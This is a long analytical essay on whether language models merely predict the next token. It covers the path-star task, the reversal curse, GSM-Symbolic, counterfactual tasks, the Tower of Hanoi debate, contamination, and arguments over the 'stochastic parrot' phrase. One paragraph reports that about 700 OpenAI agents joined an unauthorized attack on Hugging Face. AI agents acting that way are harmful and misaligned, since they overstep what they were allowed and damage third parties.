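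The limit therefore comes from combining next-token training with the order in which the answers are written. The architecture isn't the cause, because the same networks could learn the task in reverse, and more examples wouldn't help, because the shortcut would fit them equally well. The chain rule guarantees that a next-token predictor for these paths exists, but training may not find it. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) describes the task as a proposed counterexample to the idea that next-token prediction is enough to learn any task. It also reports that hiding the earlier numbers didn't work consistently.

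It is less clear how much this matters for ordinary text. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that next-token training also teaches models to write bad stories, because a writer has to plan a character's backstory before writing the conflict that depends on it. The model that chose its rhyme before writing the line is evidence against a general inability to plan, although its developers had also post-trained it. One likely reason for the difference is that partial planning often helps with ordinary text. Even a vague idea of how a line will end helps a model predict the middle a little better, whereas a vague idea of the route doesn't help with the path task.

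Post-training might teach some of what next-token training misses. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) examines a similar all-or-nothing problem, determining whether a string of 50 zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones. Changing any one digit changes the answer. A small transformer did better with next-token training followed by reinforcement learning than with next-token training alone. A model that can make notes could also solve the path task by writing the route backwards first, but it would have to learn to do that from examples or by trial and error.

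### The reversal curse

The order of the training text also matters for simple facts. For *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues trained models further on invented facts, such as that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings, but with the name and description always in the same order. When the description came first in training, the largest version of GPT-3 named the person from the description 96.7% of the time. Given the name and asked for the description, it was right 0.1% of the time.

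When training had put the name before the description and the question gave only the description, the model assigned the right name no higher probability than a random name from the training data. This suggests it hadn't partly learned the reverse and then failed to express it. Changing the model size, adding more data and including examples of other facts in both orders didn't help.

Berglund and colleagues found a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. When given the parents it had correctly named and asked for their famous child, it was right only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This experiment is less conclusive because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training data contained, and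 OpenAI may have trained it not to answer questions about private individuals. But Llama models without any such training showed the same gap.

GPT-4 can easily reverse the fact when it appears in the prompt, so the difficulty is in what training stores, not in understanding that the two statements are equivalent. Predicting "Uriah Hawthorne" after a description of the composer directly rewards the model for getting from the description to the name, but not from the name to the description.

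Later work supports this explanation. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compares Llama with GLM, a model that learns by filling gaps in text. On one of the reversal tasks, GLM was right about 80% of the time and Llama never was. A different method of further training raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text in both normal and reversed order, while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks.

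The reversal curse therefore comes from the left-to-right objective and from data in which a fact appears in only one order. Collecting more text is an inefficient remedy. Golovneva and colleagues point out that a few facts appear very often on the web while most appear rarely, so many will occur in only one order even in trillions of tokens.

Ordinary post-training didn't remove the problem from GPT-4, and there is little evidence about newer models. A reasoning model could sometimes get around it by listing famous actors and recalling each one's mother, since it learned the facts in that direction. This takes many more tokens than recalling one fact and works only if the right actor is on the list.

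## Tests on problems unlike the training data

Many sceptics claim that language models recombine what they have seen in training and fail on problems outside it. One of them, Gary Marcus, thinks that neural networks rely on shallow correlations and break down when a problem differs from their training data, because they have no symbols or rules to apply to the new case, according to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*. He once estimated about a 90% chance that current methods will fail to scale to artificial general intelligence (roughly, a system that can do any intellectual work people can).

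Several research teams have drawn similar conclusions from experiments, but "outside the training data" can mean very different things. Suppose a pupil has learned to find the area of a rectangular carpet. A question about a rectangular field changes only the wording. An L-shaped field can be split into two rectangles, so the pupil has to combine things they already know in a new way. Estimating the area of a lake from a map is a new kind of problem, because none of the pupil's formulas apply. Inventing a general method for curved shapes, such as calculus, takes a new idea.

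A system that can only recombine familiar material should still solve the rectangular field problem and, if it recombines well, the L-shaped one too. So a model that fails at a new combination is doing worse than we would expect if it "only recombines what it has seen". If the model succeeds, a sceptic can still say that it would never have invented calculus.

### New names, new numbers and irrelevant details

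GSM8K is a public collection of school mathematics problems that researchers have used to test models since 2021. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of these problems into templates and made 50 versions of each by changing names and numbers. A model that had learned how to solve the problems should do equally well on the new versions, while one that had memorized the originals should do worse.

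Most of the 25 models did worse on the new versions of the problems. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, solved 88% of the originals and 82.1% of the new versions. But GPT-4o hardly changed (95% and 94.9%), and o1-mini improved from 93% to 94.5%, so the paper's own results contradict its statement that all models did worse.

Desi Ivanova and colleagues objected that the drops were not statistically significant. A model that can solve 82.1% of such problems would get 88 or more out of 100 right by luck about 8% of the time, so Phi-3.5-mini's result alone is weak evidence. Even the drops in many models at once may not show memorization, because all the models took the same 100 original questions. If those happened to be slightly easier than the new versions, most models would do worse on the new versions anyway. Mirzadeh and colleagues disagree with the objectors' assumptions, but they concede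 that anyone who accepts them should regard the results as non-significant.

Irrelevant information had a much larger effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but both o1-mini and a Llama 3 model subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. GPT-4o solved 63.1% of such problems, o1-preview 77.4%, and Phi-3-mini 18%. Including solved versions of the same problem in the prompt greatly helped some of the weaker models, but not the others.

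These drops are too large to be due to luck. The models had probably learned that every number in a school problem belongs in the calculation, which is usually true. Pupils may learn this too, so it would have been useful to give the same problems to people. o1-preview ignored the irrelevant detail in most problems, so Mirzadeh and colleagues go too far in concluding that current models are incapable of genuine logical reasoning. Their results do show that a high score on ordinary school problems is poor evidence that a model can tell which facts matter.

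They also made problems longer by adding conditions. In one problem, the solver must find the cost of a 60-minute phone call when the price per minute falls after 10 minutes and again after 25, and large bills get a discount. When problems had two extra conditions, Phi-3.5-mini solved only 44.8% of them, but GPT-4o solved 88% and o1-preview 94%.

### Familiar tasks with different rules

A model could pass a test with new numbers because it has practised that task many times. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues therefore changed the rules of 11 familiar tasks so that the usual habits would lead to wrong answers. In base nine, for example, 45 + 38 is 84 rather than 83. A person could work this out by understanding carrying, but not from memorized sums alone.

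GPT-4 added two-digit numbers correctly 98.2% of the time in base ten but only 38.6% of the time in base nine, even when told to think step by step. In a separate check of whether it understood the instructions, it correctly gave the next number after a given one in base nine 90% of the time, so misunderstanding the rule can't explain most of its errors.

GPT-4's accuracy also fell on other tasks. It correctly predicted the output of 73.5% of short programs in Python, which numbers the items in a list from zero, but only 24.8% when the researchers described an otherwise identical language that numbers them from one. Its accuracy in judging whether chess openings were legal fell from 87.8% to 53.6% when they swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops. Guessing would give 50%. Accuracy in logical reasoning fell less, from 98.8% to 82.7%, when the premises contradicted common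 sense.

GPT-4 also did better with more common rules. It was more accurate in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11. This resembles its performance on common and rare ciphers, and suggests that much of its success came from training on particular versions of a task.

GPT-4 still did better than chance on most of the altered tasks, and models that did better on the normal version of a task usually did better on the altered version too. With 16 worked examples in its prompt, GPT-4 added correctly in base nine 88.4% of the time. These results don't support the view that models simply fail outside their training data. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist, which seems right, since 16 examples of other sums would have been little help to a system that only recited sums.

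It is also hard to make an altered task exactly as difficult as the original. Sums in base nine have slightly more digits on average than in base ten, and most people would also be slower and less accurate in base nine. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that people could overcome this with enough time. Newer models can do much harder arithmetic in unusual bases, including some of the six-digit multiplications in base seven that Liu and colleagues set.

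### Combining two known steps

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much base-nine arithmetic GPT-4 had seen. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this problem by training their own small models from scratch on artificial data. ("Chain of thought" means the intermediate steps that a model writes before it answers.)

Their models learned two operations on short strings of letters. One is the rot-13 cipher, which turns "ABCD" into "NOPQ". The other moves the first letter to the end, so "ABCD" becomes "BCDA". Each problem required two operations in a row, so there were four possible combinations. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on three of these and tested it on the fourth, which moved the first letter to the end twice.

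The models were right 100% of the time on familiar combinations and 0.01% of the time on the new one. On the new one, they always wrote the intermediate string correctly, and their final answers were wrong apparently because they continued with a combination they had practised. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or remove letters to make the string four letters long.

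This is a real failure to recombine familiar parts, and here we know exactly what the models had seen. But training on only two operations and three combinations does little to teach a model that operations can be combined freely, because learning three separate rules works equally well in training. A chatbot's training data contain an enormous variety of combinations, which makes learning a separate rule for each one much less practical. The models also quickly learned the new combination when Zhao and colleagues trained them further on data that included a small share of it (about 0.015%).

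Two larger existing models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B, showed similar patterns when trained on this artificial task. The result is therefore not limited to tiny models, but the experiment still tests what models learned from a narrow task, not what they can do with everything else they have learned.

Zhao and colleagues support their view with a theorem as well:

expected test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks as the training data grow

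B is the largest loss possible on any problem, and Δ measures how much the test problems differ from the training problems, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap). The right-hand side is only an upper limit on the loss, so the fact that it grows with Δ doesn't prove that models get worse as problems become less familiar. If a model trains on four-digit multiplication and is tested on eight-digit multiplication, Δ is 1 and the limit is 2B or a little more, which rules out nothing because the loss can't exceed B anyway. A model that had learned the correct procedure would have no loss on either set of problems, and the theorem would still be true.

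### The Tower of Hanoi

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on increasingly large versions of four puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which you move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves.

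All the models solved small puzzles and failed almost completely at large ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Around that point they also started to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the full solution procedure in the prompt made no real difference. The Apple researchers concluded that these models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning tasks.

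In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) replied that the experiment had mostly measured how much the models could write. (He credits Claude Opus with most of the writing.) He estimated that each move takes about ten tokens, and the models could write at most 64,000.

| Disks | Moves needed | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
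| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

No model could have written out the solution for 15 disks, so failing there isn't evidence about reasoning. But the models were already failing at eight or nine disks, where the list of moves takes up less than a tenth of the output limit. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models stopped because the answer was getting long, as some of them wrote. That doesn't fit the errors very well, because a model that had merely stopped early would have left a correct but unfinished list. With eight disks, Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move typically came after about 40 of the 255 required moves.

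Part of the sharp drop described as a "collapse" can be explained by the length of the solution, since each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. DeepSeek-R1 solved the puzzle with eight disks 18.2% of the time. A constant error rate of 0.67% per move would produce that score, along with about 81% for five disks and 3% for nine. But a constant error rate can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks before its first mistake, but made a mistake within 50 moves with 12 disks.

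Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They did this with "very high accuracy", though he ran only a few trials. This is good evidence that they knew the procedure, but not that they could solve an unfamiliar problem. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, and Shojaee and colleagues point out that the models had probably seen the program in training. The puzzle's familiarity also makes it a poor test of whether models fail outside their training data. It tests whether a model can write out hundreds of steps of a well-known procedure without a mistake.

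In the River Crossing puzzle, several actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Lawsen pointed out that the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, so Shojaee and colleagues had marked models wrong for not solving impossible puzzles. This was a serious mistake, and they removed these cases from a revised version of the paper. But the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, where the solution takes only 11 moves. An output limit can't explain that, and neither can a small error rate per move, since Claude could make 31 correct moves in a row to solve the Tower of Hanoi with five disks.

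### Contamination

Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models did badly at River Crossing because larger versions of the puzzle are rare on the web. That may be right, but they inferred it from the models' failures. If we call a puzzle unfamiliar because models fail at it, we can't use it as evidence that models fail at unfamiliar puzzles. It is better to measure how common a task is before looking at the results, as McCoy and colleagues did when they counted ciphers in a sample of web text.

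Researchers have the opposite problem when a model succeeds, because it may be recalling an answer that it seems to have worked out. This can happen through contamination, when test problems or very similar ones get into the model's training data. GSM8K has been public for years, and 21 of the 25 models in the study by Mirzadeh and colleagues did noticeably better on the original problems than they typically did on the new versions. This could be a sign of contamination, though the statistical objection applies here too.

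Comparing two years of the same competition can also reveal that test problems were in the training data. AIME is an annual American mathematics competition for school students. Shojaee and colleagues report that models did worse on the 2025 problems than on the 2024 ones, although people had done better in 2025. The 2024 problems had been available for longer, so the most likely explanation is that some of them, with their solutions, were in the training data.

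Keeping the test secret prevents exact copying, but it doesn't prove the problems are unlike the training data. Somebody may have published a similar problem years ago, and developers can train models on many problems of the same type. To rule this out, researchers would need to search the training data, which companies rarely disclose, and decide how similar two problems can be before one counts as a copy. Wu and colleagues admit they can't know how often their altered rules appeared in the training data, and Zhao and colleagues say they can't measure how unfamiliar a problem is to a commercial model.

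A sceptic can therefore always respond to a success by saying that the training data must have contained something similar. Sometimes this is true. But if the sceptic says it after every success, and takes every failure as proof that the problem was new, no result can count against the claim. To make the claim testable, the sceptic has to say beforehand which problems are new enough.

### Newer games and mathematics

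Tests on problems designed to be new now give very different results from the experiments of 2023 to 2025. The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes tests that are easy for people and hard for AI, released *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026. It consists of interactive environments, similar to simple video games, whose rules the player has to discover. People can solve all of them, but the best score by a leading model at release was about 0.5%. GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% by September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

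On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, one that uses memory-management features designed by OpenAI. A harness is the program that connects a model to the test and manages what it can see and remember. The lower score came from the foundation's standard harness, which is the fair way to compare models from different companies. But Astra scored 37 percentage points higher when it had better help keeping track of what had happened, so many of its failures with the standard harness were not due to misunderstanding an unfamiliar game.

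These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that models fail at new kinds of problem. OpenAI may have trained Astra on similar games, and outsiders can't check whether it did. Even then, Astra would have had to apply what it learned to games with different rules, which is much of what sceptics said models couldn't do.

There has been a similar change in mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very difficult problems compiled by Epoch AI. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, published by QbitAI in September 2026, reports that the best model solved about 5% of them in July 2025 and that Astra has now scored 97.6%. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI has since corrected many of the problems and reduced the set from 50 to 43, but corrections alone can't explain such a large increase. But the people who wrote the problems already knew the answers,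 so solving them doesn't require finding a new result.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. If they are correct and original, they are better evidence about whether a model can produce new ideas. Many come with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. That makes a logical gap very unlikely, but people still have to check that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim and that nobody had already proved it. OpenAI acknowledges that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Mathematicians have had almost no time to examine the manuscripts.

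Some research remains difficult for models. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tested AI agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI. These agents are models that can run programs and work by themselves for long periods. They had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the two papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question.

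This is a good design because the papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't have read the answers. Two papers are a very small sample, though, and authors may favour their own approach. The contrast with mathematics may also have more to do with how easily results can be checked than with how novel the problems are. A model can often tell whether a proof works, and developers can reward it for finding one, but judging whether an experiment was worth doing is much harder.

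### Naming the failure in advance

Bender and Koller named a task in advance when they argued that no model trained only on text could do simple arithmetic, and they were wrong. Few sceptics have been so specific. Marcus's estimate of 90% is about a real outcome, but it isn't tied to a task that models should fail in the meantime. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* treats his view as a claim that evidence could refute, and notes that newer models have overcome some of the failures he cited.

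In most of the experimental papers, researchers found tasks that current models failed and then drew conclusions about models in general. Mirzadeh and colleagues, for example, trained Phi-3.5 on problems with one extra condition, found that it got no better at problems with two, and suggested that more training data would not improve models' reasoning. But o1-preview could already solve 94% of the problems with two extra conditions. Mirzadeh and colleagues attribute the o1 models' better results to improvements in data and later training, and point out that these models still made mistakes when a problem contained irrelevant details. That is a fair description of the results, but it is narrower than their claim about models in general.

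In the dispute about the Tower of Hanoi, both sides changed their arguments but not their conclusions. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible puzzles and the towers with more than 12 disks, which was reasonable because the models had failed well before those sizes. Lawsen first calculated that models would run out of tokens at about seven disks, which would have explained the collapse, but he had assumed that they wrote out the full list of moves at every step of their reasoning. When readers pointed out that they don't, the limit rose to 12 or 13 disks and no longer matched the results. He then argued that the models had stopped early when they could have continued, but he had much less evidence for this.

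People can reasonably narrow a claim after a model passes a test, as long as they admit that the earlier version was false. Someone who once said that models can't solve unfamiliar problems might now say that they can't do original research. This could be true, and it is specific enough to test. For instance, a sceptic could predict that next year's agents will also fail to answer the central questions of unpublished papers to their authors' satisfaction, and say how many successes would prove the prediction wrong.

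## What the phrases do in public argument and research

If sceptics name a test in advance, the result can show that they are wrong. Most people who call a model a "stochastic parrot" in public don't name one, and critics conclude that they use the phrase to end the discussion. This conclusion is about how people think and talk, so it needs evidence too, and there is less evidence for it than the critics suggest.

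### Do lower-level explanations satisfy people too easily?

The closest evidence comes from experiments on scientific explanations. In *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect* (Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, 2016), 259 people rated explanations from −3 (very poor) to 3 (very good). One example concerned why male lizards bob their heads more when they see another male. A good explanation was that they are defending their territory, while a bad one only repeated that lizards bob their heads in the mating season. Half of the participants read explanations like these, and the other half read versions with added detail from a more basic science, such as a remark that aggression goes with higher testosterone. Experts confirmed that this detail explained nothing more, and the researchers kept all the versions about equally long.

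Explanations with the extra detail got an average rating of 1.26, compared with 1.04 for those without it. Quality mattered far more, since good explanations averaged 1.76 and bad ones 0.53. In Patrick Ammerman's report on the team's work, Weisberg calls the effect a "bump" and stresses that people could still tell good explanations from bad. In social science, however, explanations with added psychology got lower ratings. Among the participants recruited online, but not among the students, the detail mostly helped the bad explanations, raising their average rating from 0.52 to 0.99.

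Later researchers have had trouble repeating this study, which people might cite to explain why "it just predicts the next token" satisfies listeners. In *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments, some with identical materials, and didn't find the effect in any of them. FORRT's database of replications records another failure under the entry *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*. That attempt also found no significant difference between good and bad explanations, so it may have been too insensitive to detect a small effect.

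The evidence is better for the narrower case of irrelevant neuroscience in explanations of psychology. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff et al., 2024) cites an analysis of 60 experiments, which found that such neuroscience made explanations mildly more appealing to laypeople. In the paper's own online study of 430 people, neuroscience raised ratings mostly among those with less expertise. But in a classroom exercise repeated for years with 887 students in total, adding neuroscience lowered a good explanation's average rating from 0.83 to 0.28, on a scale from −2 to 2.

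*People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* (2018) reports that people also prefer explanations that include an empty label for the thing explained, a finding that may be more relevant to "stochastic parrot". Someone who hears that a chatbot invents references "because it's a stochastic parrot" might feel that they have learned why, though they have mostly learned a name some people use for chatbots.

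None of these experiments measured whether people stopped asking questions. A reader can rate an explanation highly and still want to know more. Next-token prediction also isn't an irrelevant detail, since it helped McCoy and colleagues predict which ciphers GPT-4 would get wrong.

There is little research on how descriptions of AI affect readers. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026), Bender and Inie mention findings that people expect more competence from something called "artificial intelligence" than from "sophisticated statistical models". In *Assistant, Parrot, or Colonizing Loudspeaker?* (2024), Gupta, Atef and colleagues discussed their own experiences to explore how metaphors for ChatGPT frame people's thinking, but those experiences can't show how a metaphor affects other readers.

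No published experiment seems to have tested whether phrases like "just next-token prediction" stop people from inquiring further. Researchers could show people a chatbot's answer to a multiplication problem and tell half of them that the chatbot just predicts the next token. They could then count how many in each group check the answer and how many ask how the chatbot got it. The people who were told this might well be more likely to check the answer but less likely to ask how the chatbot got it.

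Until someone does this, we have only individual cases, and they support different conclusions. *A.I. Isn't People*, in the newsletter Today in Tabs, uses a low-level description to treat an open question as settled. It rejects a journalist's statement that nobody really understands how language models work, because the programmer Andrej Karpathy wrote a working model in 200 lines of code and explained every part. But the code specifies how to train and run a model, not what the trained parameters do. Nobody could learn from that code that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyme before writing the line.

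Other people with a deflationary view have gone on to ask more questions. Ted Underwood contrasts researchers who dismissed models as "parrots" with Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans, who also doubt that models are minds in the making but treat them as a cultural technology, a new way of organizing and passing on what people have written. This view raises questions about whose writing a model passes on and what gets lost, which someone who thinks of a chatbot as a person might never ask.

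### Piper's charge against Harper

In June 2025 *The Atlantic* published Tyler Austin Harper's essay "What Happens When People Don't Understand How AI Works". Harper calls language models "impressive probability gadgets" that write by making statistically informed guesses about the next word, not by thinking (quoted by jsr6720 in *AI and the man behind the curtain*). He wrote partly to protect people, hoping that those who understand what these models can and can't do may be spared the worst consequences (quoted in Slashdot's *'AI Is Not Intelligent'*). He also cites a survey in which 56% of AI experts, but only 17% of American adults, thought that AI would make the United States better, and he considers the public's suspicion something to build on.

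In 2026, Kelsey Piper, writing in The Argument, called the idea that AIs only parrot or predict the next word "highbrow misinformation", a term Joseph Heath coined for climate claims that circulate among well-informed readers. Such claims are rarely false as worded, but most readers come to believe something false, and the accurate version is often buried deep in the text.

Piper argues on technical grounds that later training makes chatbots more than next-token predictors, and she also describes what one did for her. She asked Claude to find a base model that would run on her laptop, and it installed one within five minutes. In another window, Claude was modifying a video game. When the game crashed, Claude found her screenshot of the error message, identified the fault and fixed it. This is good evidence against Harper's statement that language models are not smart "in any meaningful or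 recognizably human sense" if being smart means being able to do such things, but it is not evidence either way if being smart means having experiences. Piper thinks critics who mean consciousness should say so, instead of talking about tokens.

Her charge of misinformation is harder to support, because it requires that readers came away with false beliefs, and she gives no evidence about what Harper's readers believe. She also treats his essay as a rebuttal of the claim that AI will transform the world. But Briefly's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not Intelligent* quotes Harper as writing that to call AI a con isn't to deny that it is remarkable or useful, or that it will change the world. Piper reports that Harper later promoted the essay as an answer to people who expect AI to transform employment soon. If so, he was using it to support a conclusion he had disclaimed in the essay.

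Piper also concedes too much when she writes that the claim about word prediction would, if true, justify dismissing both the industry's hype and the warnings about AI acting against people's interests. Neither dismissal follows from that claim alone, so she could have accepted Harper's account of how chatbots write and still rejected what he infers from it.

A language model's text can do damage, whether or not the model understands anything, because other programs carry out the commands that it writes as an agent. Some people overlook this and dismiss warnings about AI because a model "only produces text". METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) reports that about 700 OpenAI agents joined an unauthorized attack on the company Hugging Face in July.

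One reader of Piper's article defended Harper outright. The reader insisted that every language model is a next-token predictor and argued that companies work hard to make users feel they are talking to a mind, partly by hiding the text that surrounds each user's message. When the reader asked Claude to add a major feature to a program, Claude introduced subtle bugs that took so long to find that the work took at least as long as it would have without Claude. The reader also asked where all the new software is if these tools increase programmers' productivity so much.

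That question is more useful than the dispute over the word "predictor", because people can count new programs. Much of the rest of the exchange was about who is biased. Piper thinks journalists are scornful of AI because they are unusually good at writing and AI still writes worse than they do. The reader replied that writers are the people most likely to be awed by it. Both offered only personal impressions, and both could be right about the writers they happen to read.

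### How an ambiguous phrase creates agreement

Harper and his defender agree that models only predict words. Harper's point is that the models don't think, while much of his defender's argument is about where a chatbot's information comes from. Someone could accept either point and reject the other.

"Stochastic parrot" allows even more of this because the original paper made several kinds of criticism. SE Gyges thinks it should have been at least two papers, one about the ethics of building and using language models and one about whether they handle meaning. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* separated seven claims that people now make using the phrase, though the list was incomplete.

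Suppose three members of a library committee oppose buying a chatbot, and all of them call it a stochastic parrot. One worries about invented references, another about electricity use, and the third thinks a machine can't understand a reader's question. The shared phrase obscures their different reasons until a supplier offers a model that gives correct references. The first member is then satisfied, the second wants to know how much power it uses, and the third doesn't think anything important has changed.

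People with different reasons often campaign under one slogan without settling their differences first, and there is nothing dishonest about that. But it causes problems when new evidence appears, because a result that should change one person's mind seems irrelevant to the group. A shared slogan can also mislead opponents. Another of Piper's readers, who shared her frustration with the phrase, complained that some people act as if refuting it proved that superintelligence will arrive within ten years.

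Eryk Salvaggio, a writer and artist sympathetic to the 2021 paper, admits in *🎯🦜* (2026) that he may not understand what other people imagine a stochastic parrot to be. He uses the term to mean "systems that produce fluent text with no informed intention and operate without accountability". A model that solved every problem in mathematics could still fit this description. He also finds it hard to accept the 2021 paper's claim that a language model's text isn't based on any model of the reader's mind, because companies adjust these systems to suit an imagined reader.

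A comment on Astral Codex Ten distinguishes the paper's authors, who have a theory of mind and language, from members of the public who dismiss the whole subject out of a general disdain for AI. The Algorithmic Bridge's *On the Dangers of Overused AI Metaphors* had made a similar complaint about two years after the paper appeared, comparing the phrase to a flag that shows which side a writer is on. The complaint is more credible because that essay leans towards the parrot side of the debate. But the paper's arguments are no weaker because other people use the phrase without giving them.

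### A guard against imagining a mind

The best defence of the phrase is that people need reminding that fluent text may have no person behind it. When we read such text in a language we know, we imagine somebody who meant it, and companies encourage this. In El Español's interview *Emily Bender, experta en IA*, Bender mentions chatbots that use the word "I" and display moving dots while they process a reply, as if a person were typing. Bender and Inie add that wording such as "ChatGPT helps students" hides who is responsible, because it leaves out the company that sells the chatbot and the school that adopted it. They recommend writing about what people use a system to do, and asking what it is "good for" instead of "good at".

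Naming who used a model is often an improvement. Readers know whom to complain to if they read "The city used a language model to reject benefit claims" rather than "AI rejected the claims." But researchers sometimes need to know what a model is good at, regardless of how anyone uses it. For example, researchers testing whether a model can break into a computer network want to find out before anyone uses it to try.

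The reminder also doesn't need a premise as strong as Bender's, that there is no mind behind the text. Fluent text is weak evidence of a mind, as Block's imaginary machine shows, and knowing that is enough reason to be careful with a chatbot. It is unclear whether the phrase makes people more careful. Bender and Inie cite a 2025 article which found that people who know less about AI are more willing to use it, but that is a correlation, and learning how AI works involves more than learning a slogan.

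Others defend the phrase for keeping attention on labour, resources and accountability. Salvaggio (2026), in *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*, thinks the parrot description still holds for agents, which he calls a "stochastic flock". But he warns critics against adding "and it doesn't even work!" He argues that systems that don't work wouldn't threaten anyone's job, and that if the industry were going to fail anyway, its critics would only have to wait. He worries about software that works for the person who requested it but harms someone else. For example, a budgeting program might suit a single man but lead to overdraft fees for a single mother because of one fixed number in the code.

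Salvaggio is right that critics don't have to deny what models can do. But he goes a little too far about jobs, because an employer who wrongly believes a system works may lay people off anyway.

Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, criticize both those who use some form of the parrot metaphor to counter hype and those who treat each improvement in the models as a reason to revise the critique. Ray and Guest think both groups miss the real issue, which is "what kind of working is happening and at whose cost". They want to keep the phrase but use it with "mechanistic precision", to specify what people give up when they delegate thinking and who bears the consequences.

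Making a model more capable certainly doesn't settle who is harmed by it, but it isn't clear that raising that question requires calling the model a stochastic parrot. A pupil who has a chatbot write an essay loses the practice of writing one, and would lose just as much by paying a brilliant human ghostwriter. The low wages of people who label training data are equally wrong or acceptable whether or not the finished model understands language. If the phrase is supposed to describe the mechanism precisely, then discoveries about the mechanism, such as the planned rhymes, have to count as evidence for or against it.

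### "Understands" and "reasons"

Words that present a model as more than it may be can stop inquiry in the same way. Bender and Inie quote the computer scientist Drew McDermott's 1976 warning that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what the program was meant to show. McDermott advised calling it "G0034" instead and seeing whether the researcher could convince anyone that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

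We can also replace "reasoning model" with "a model that writes intermediate tokens before it answers", and then ask what those tokens contribute. When He and colleagues replaced small models' intermediate tokens with filler, accuracy fell to the level of guessing, so the content of those tokens mattered in that task. But when Haiku explained how it had added two numbers, it described a method it hadn't used. The word "reasoning" makes it easy to miss that these are separate findings.

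"Understands" also leads people to expect abilities a model may not have. Someone told that GPT-4 understands shift ciphers would be surprised by how badly it did with a shift of two. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* argues that in people one skill often predicts similar skills, while AI systems can do very well on some problems and fail on others much like them. Someone who says that a model understands a subject should therefore say which other tasks it should be able to do.

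Piper comes close to doing this. She says that for almost any task on a computer, the best way to predict what Claude will do is to ask what a very smart, very motivated person would do. This inflationary claim could be wrong, and a reader suggested a possible counterexample by asking whether she would give Claude a credit card and let it book her flights and hotels.

Other inflationary claims include predictions that no evidence could contradict. In *When it Comes to AI*, Cal Newport quotes a speaker who compares a language model to a baby that runs little experiments to find out what to say, and that will become conscious at some point, though we won't know when. Newport objects that this confuses how the models work. His objection is fair, because the speaker's claim about experiments is a claim about mechanism. That claim is false of pretraining, though closer to the truth about reinforcement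 learning. The prediction about consciousness can't be checked, since the speaker says there is no good test.

McDermott's advice also applies to people who would rename the loop "PARROT". They would also be assuming the answer, and could instead call the loop G0034 and examine what it does.

### Turning the phrase into a claim

To test whether a new chatbot is just a stochastic parrot, people first have to agree on what the phrase means. *Against LLM Reductionism* warns against assuming that a model works internally in the way its training objective suggests, so it is better to choose a claim about what the chatbot does. For example, the claim could be that it repeats what people usually write, even when the question calls for a different answer. This claim doesn't cover consciousness or accountability, which need separate arguments.

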